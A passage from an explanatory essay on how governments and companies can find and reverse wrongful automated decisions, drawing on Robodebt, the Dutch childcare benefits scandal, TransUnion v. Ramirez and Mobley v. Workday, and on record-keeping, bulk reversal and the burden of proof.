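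13 × (A$1,000 − A$0) × 0.5 = A$6,500

Averaging works only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, and many people on benefits do not. If Mei could not explain the difference with evidence such as old payslips, the government treated the debt as real. It could then take the money from her later benefits, her tax refund or her bank account.

The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021).

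Some people appealed and won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit disputes, ruled against income averaging, and similar decisions followed. The department accepted the result for each person but kept using the method on everyone else. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that this attracted little attention because the tribunal's first-tier decisions were not public and would have become public only if the government had appealed. By not appealing, the government kept people with identical cases from learning that they could win.

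The government found it harder to limit the effects of court cases that threatened the whole method. In November 2019 lawyers filed a class action. That same month the government conceded in a separate test case that a debt based on averaging was invalid, and it stopped using the method.

The government then promised to withdraw the debts and refund the money. By the 2021 settlement it had returned A$707.9 million, and it agreed to pay another A$112 million, mainly in place of interest. About 202,000 of the 648,000 people in the class action received nothing from the settlement but still gave up their right to sue. The judge thought their claims were weak because the government had calculated their debts from payslips and other real records.

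A royal commission later published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen. The documents supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared. In June 2026 the court replaced the old settlement with one worth up to A$548.5 million more (Federal Court of Australia, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, 2026). Of this, A$475 million is for compensation, including a A$35 million commission for the company that funded the litigation. That company has since appealed over its payout (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026).

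People who repaid money they did not owe can take a fixed payment of A$1,750 without proving any loss, or ask for an individual assessment that might bring them more. The court expected the last fixed payments by February 2027 and the last individually assessed payments by July 2028, nearly nine years after the scheme ended.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid parents an allowance for most of their childcare costs, and parents had to pay the rest. If a parent could not show that she had paid her full share, the authority could demand the whole year's allowance back. A parent who received €11,000 and was €100 short on her own contribution could owe all of it. Officials often stopped payments first and then asked for documents without saying which ones were missing.

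From 2013 the authority also used a statistical model trained on past cases to score applications for risk of error or fraud. Staff examined the applications with the highest scores but did not know what had raised the scores. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and the Dutch data protection authority later found its use unlawful and discriminatory. The model was only one cause of the scandal. It selected some people for checks, but the repayment rule turned small mistakes into ruinous debts, and officials also investigated whole groups of parents because they used the same childcare agency.

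Parents appealed and mostly lost. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, so if the authority had followed the rule, parents could not win by showing that it was unjust. A critical ombudsman's report in 2017 did not end the practice. A persistent lawyer, two members of parliament and journalists eventually exposed it. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the following month.

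The government promised each victim at least €30,000 and took over many of their debts. But parents had to apply by the end of 2023. About 70,000 did, and by 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 as victims. Many were still waiting in 2026 for a decision on their further losses.

### Six steps, and the records they need

A decision-maker that finds a systematic fault could correct it without waiting for anyone to complain. But each step of the correction requires records that the decision-maker must have started keeping before it knew about the fault.

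| Step | What the decision-maker does | What it must have recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Stop new harm | Switches off the faulty rule and suspends its penalties | Which flag led to which penalty |
| Find those affected | Searches for every case that the fault could have changed | Software version, settings, input and score for each case |
| Reverse without an application | Restores the person's earlier status | What that status was |
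| Undo copies | Sends a correction to everyone who received the flag | Who received it, and when |
| Repay | Returns the money with interest | Every amount taken or withheld |
| Notify | Explains the error and how to claim further losses | Current contact details |

Suppose a social network updates its language model on 3 March and discovers on 20 May that the new version flags people for quoting threats. If the log gives the model version for each flag, the company can list everyone that version flagged. Otherwise, it has to search every flag in the period. It can then run a corrected model on the posts and reverse any flags it doesn't reproduce, but only if it kept the posts as the original model received them.

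Besides the model, the version number has to cover the written instructions, the threshold and the program that collects the posts, because changes to these can cause just as many errors. When software ranks people, as in hiring, the company also needs the scores of everyone it assessed, because a low score can harm someone who was never formally flagged.

Keeping all these records creates its own privacy problem. A company could store the full evidence for people it flagged and only the version, score and date for the rest. It should keep the records for at least as long as people can sue. The EU's AI Act will require organisations to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. That minimum would have done little to help a Michigan worker accused in 2014 over a claim from 2008.

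Robodebt is good evidence for reversing decisions without requiring people to apply. The government used its own records to issue refunds and had returned nearly all the money by 2021. For the 2026 compensation, people had to register, and about 125,000 did, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). Even if all of them had received an unlawful debt, they would be under 30% of the 433,000 people who did. Some of those who didn't register may have decided the money wasn't worth the trouble, but others had presumably moved, died or stopped opening letters from the government.

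Australia still relies on people to apply for compensation. In October 2026 it invited more than 50,000 people to apply over unlawful benefit suspensions, according to Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026). If the government knows whom to invite, it could probably pay them a basic sum without requiring an application.

Organisations can easily forget the copies of a false flag that they have sent to others. A landlord who received one in April may still have it in June, after the screening firm has deleted its own. Under Article 19 of the GDPR, an organisation that corrects or erases someone's data must tell everyone it gave them to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. US credit law requires less, since the person generally has to ask the agency to notify earlier recipients. False flags can also survive as training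 data. If a company trains its next model on 49,950 of them labelled as violations, that model will learn to make the same mistakes.

A lump-sum repayment may count as income and reduce someone's benefits. In September 2026 the Australian parliament passed a law to prevent this, which OPAX lists as the *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). The Robodebt payments will also be tax-free, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

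### TransUnion v. Ramirez: a false flag in a drawer

Few laws require a decision-maker to take these steps, so people usually need a lawsuit that covers everyone affected. In the United States, the Supreme Court has made such lawsuits harder for people who were falsely flagged but have not yet had the flag used against them.

Sergio Ramirez, the car buyer in the first section, sued on behalf of 8,185 people whom TransUnion had matched by name alone to a list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had sent only 1,853 of their reports to other businesses during the seven months the case covered. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that the other 6,332 could not sue over the alerts in federal court, because an error in an internal file is not by itself a concrete harm. Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared such an error to a defamatory letter left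 in a desk drawer.

The majority also rejected the argument that the 6,332 had faced a serious risk of harm, because they had not shown that the risk had materialized or that they had even known about it. SCOTUSblog reports that all 8,185 had also complained about confusing letters from TransUnion, but only Ramirez could sue over them. Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, thought it was common sense that a letter calling someone a possible terrorist does harm, according to the Los Angeles Times.

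The desk-drawer comparison is reasonable up to a point, because federal courts would otherwise have to hear cases about mistakes that never affected anyone. But a private letter may never be sent, whereas TransUnion's business was selling the contents of its files. A person could sue only if she had happened to apply for credit in those seven months. The ruling also gives companies less reason to correct errors early, since they owe nothing in federal court for a false flag until they pass it on. People whose false flags were never passed on may still be able to sue in some state courts, or a regulator can act for them.

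The case also depended on TransUnion's records of which reports it had sent out, which allowed the two sides to agree on the figure of 1,853. If a company kept no such records, the people it flagged might all be unable to prove that the flag was sent to anyone.

### Mobley v. Workday: finding people who were never told

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software many employers use to handle applications, and was rejected every time. He sued in California in 2023, alleging that Workday's AI recommendations discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday says that it only sells software and that employers make the decisions.

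In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim against Workday. Workday had objected that there might be hundreds of millions of them. Lin answered in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice". Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025).

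Joining the case against Workday was complicated because rejected applicants rarely know which software assessed them. Under the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Opt-In Plan* (2025), applicants had to learn of the case from social media because Judge Lin ruled out notices on Workday's platform. They then listed the employers they had applied to, and an administrator checked the names against Workday's list of customers that used the AI features. The plaintiffs must eventually show that the software did not recommend them, so they will need records from those employers.

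More than 15,000 people joined the case against Workday. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that there is no evidence that its AI scored most of them, and that the plaintiffs' expert could not analyse age because the data contain no ages. It also opposes a broader class action over race, sex, age and disability. Lin will hear both disputes on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

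Workday's best argument may be that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. If so, the feature may not have caused them. But accounts from people who chose to join a lawsuit are a poor substitute for comparing similar applicants with and without the feature. That comparison requires applicants' scores, outcomes and ages to be kept together. If nobody does this, a court may be unable to tell a discriminatory system from a fair one.

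### Representative actions in Europe

The EU's Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023, lets approved organisations sue companies on behalf of many consumers. It covers breaches of the GDPR and the AI Act. The organisation can ask a court to stop a practice, to order compensation, or both. Each country decides whether people must join a claim for compensation or are included unless they opt out. The directive applies to businesses, so it would be of little use against a tax authority or benefits office.

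Stopping a system is easier than getting compensation for everyone it misjudged. In 2020 a coalition of civil society groups persuaded a court in The Hague to halt SyRI, a Dutch system that looked for welfare fraud by combining government databases. The court found that SyRI violated the right to private life without needing to identify anyone it had wrongly flagged. But the CJEU has held since 2023 that people can get compensation for a GDPR breach only if they suffered damage. The damage doesn't have to reach a minimum level of seriousness, but anxiety over a false flag may differ from person to person, which makes a group claim harder.

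Few group cases so far concern automated decisions. In November 2025 Worker Info Exchange, which campaigns for gig workers, threatened Uber with a collective claim in Amsterdam over the software that sets drivers' pay. Dutch law lets such claims cover everyone affected in the country unless they opt out. No European court appears to have yet ordered compensation for a whole group over automated decisions.

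### Automatic reversal or case-by-case review

Reversing flags in bulk is quick and reaches people who never complain, but it also clears some who broke the rules. In the first section's example, software flagged 59,450 people, 49,950 of them wrongly. Suppose the company learns that most errors come from quoted threats, and a search for quotations finds 42,000 of the flags, 39,000 of them false. It could reverse all 42,000 and have staff read the other 17,450. The table assumes that staff recognise 80% of the false flags they read and never clear a violator.

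| Approach | False flags left | Violators cleared | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for appeals | 45,954 | 0 | 860 |
| Read every flag | 9,990 | 0 | 9,900 |
| Reverse every flag | 0 | 9,500 | almost none |
| Reverse flags on quotations, read the rest | 2,190 | 3,000 | 2,900 |

If a company can find out why its software failed, the last approach is usually better than the two simpler ones. It is better than reading every flag unless clearing a violator is more than 2.6 times as bad as leaving a false flag in place, and better than reversing everything unless leaving a false flag in place is at least three times as bad as clearing a violator.

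These totals don't show who is harmed by the mistakes. If 3,000 people who really made threats get their accounts back, the harm falls on the people they threatened. The company could restore the accounts but keep the posts hidden until someone has read them, starting with cases where a person was threatened by name. In hiring, the employer has usually given the job to someone else, who did nothing wrong and should not lose it. The rejected applicant can get money or a new assessment for the next vacancy, but not the original job.

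The case for automatic reversal is stronger for benefit debts. Some people whose Robodebts the government withdrew had probably been overpaid, and taxpayers bore that loss. But the loss could not exceed the amount of the debts, whereas the false accusations led to hunger, illness and, in some cases, suicide.

Compensation is harder to automate because losses differ so much. A fixed sum is fast to pay, but one as large as the Dutch €30,000 attracts many applicants who were not victims, and staff must then check every application, which delays payment to those who were. Australia's A$1,750 attracts fewer such applicants but falls far short of what some people lost. Assessing each person's losses costs more, and the Robodebt settlement allows up to A$60 million for administration, about an eighth of the compensation. SBS News reported that the royal commission thought a compensation scheme would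 be too complex and preferred to raise benefits for everyone. That would help many people in need, but not victims who had since found work.

### Reversing the burden of proof

MiDAS and Robodebt both treated silence as confirmation. Simple arithmetic shows how weak that evidence was. Let π be the system's precision, u the share of guilty people who do not reply, and v the share of innocent people who do not:

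probability that a silent person is guilty = π·u / (π·u + (1 − π)·v)

Suppose that 15% of the people an automated system accuses are guilty, roughly the rate for MiDAS's automated findings, and that 90% of the guilty and 60% of the innocent fail to reply. A person's silence then raises the probability of guilt only from 15% to 21%. For it to reach 80%, guilty people would have to be about 23 times as likely as innocent ones to stay silent, which is implausible when the notices go to accounts that nobody reads.

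One proposal is therefore to shift the burden of proof to the decision-maker when a system's measured precision falls below a set level. If the level were 80%, the decision-maker would have to prove each flag unless an audit showed that at least 80% of them were right. Those flags, including past ones from the same version of the software, would lapse if staff did not confirm them with evidence within, say, 60 days. The company in the example would need about 30 staff to confirm all 59,450 flags in that time. If it hired nobody, everyone would be cleared, so delay would hurt the company rather than the people it had accused.

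Parts of this already exist in law. US credit agencies must delete an entry they cannot verify, but only after someone disputes it. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, let courts presume that a product was defective if its maker refuses to disclose evidence. These rules cover only injuries, damaged property and lost data, so they would not help someone wrongly found to have committed fraud.

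A company could evade a precision threshold by not measuring its precision, so the burden would have to move whenever it had no recent audit. It could also mix a bad system's flags with a good one's to raise the average, so the rule should apply separately to each version and each type of violation. An understaffed agency would also have to let real fraud go. That objection is harder to answer, but the agency could still use the flags to decide which cases to investigate first.

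The threshold may be too generous for governments. When it approved the 2021 Robodebt settlement, the Federal Court of Australia said that a state must have a proper legal basis for a debt before claiming it, and noted that many of the recipients were poorly equipped to challenge such a claim. On that principle, an agency should have to prove every accusation of fraud, even if 95% of its flags are right. A threshold makes more sense for private decisions with milder consequences, such as suspending an account, where a company could not reasonably prove every case in advance.
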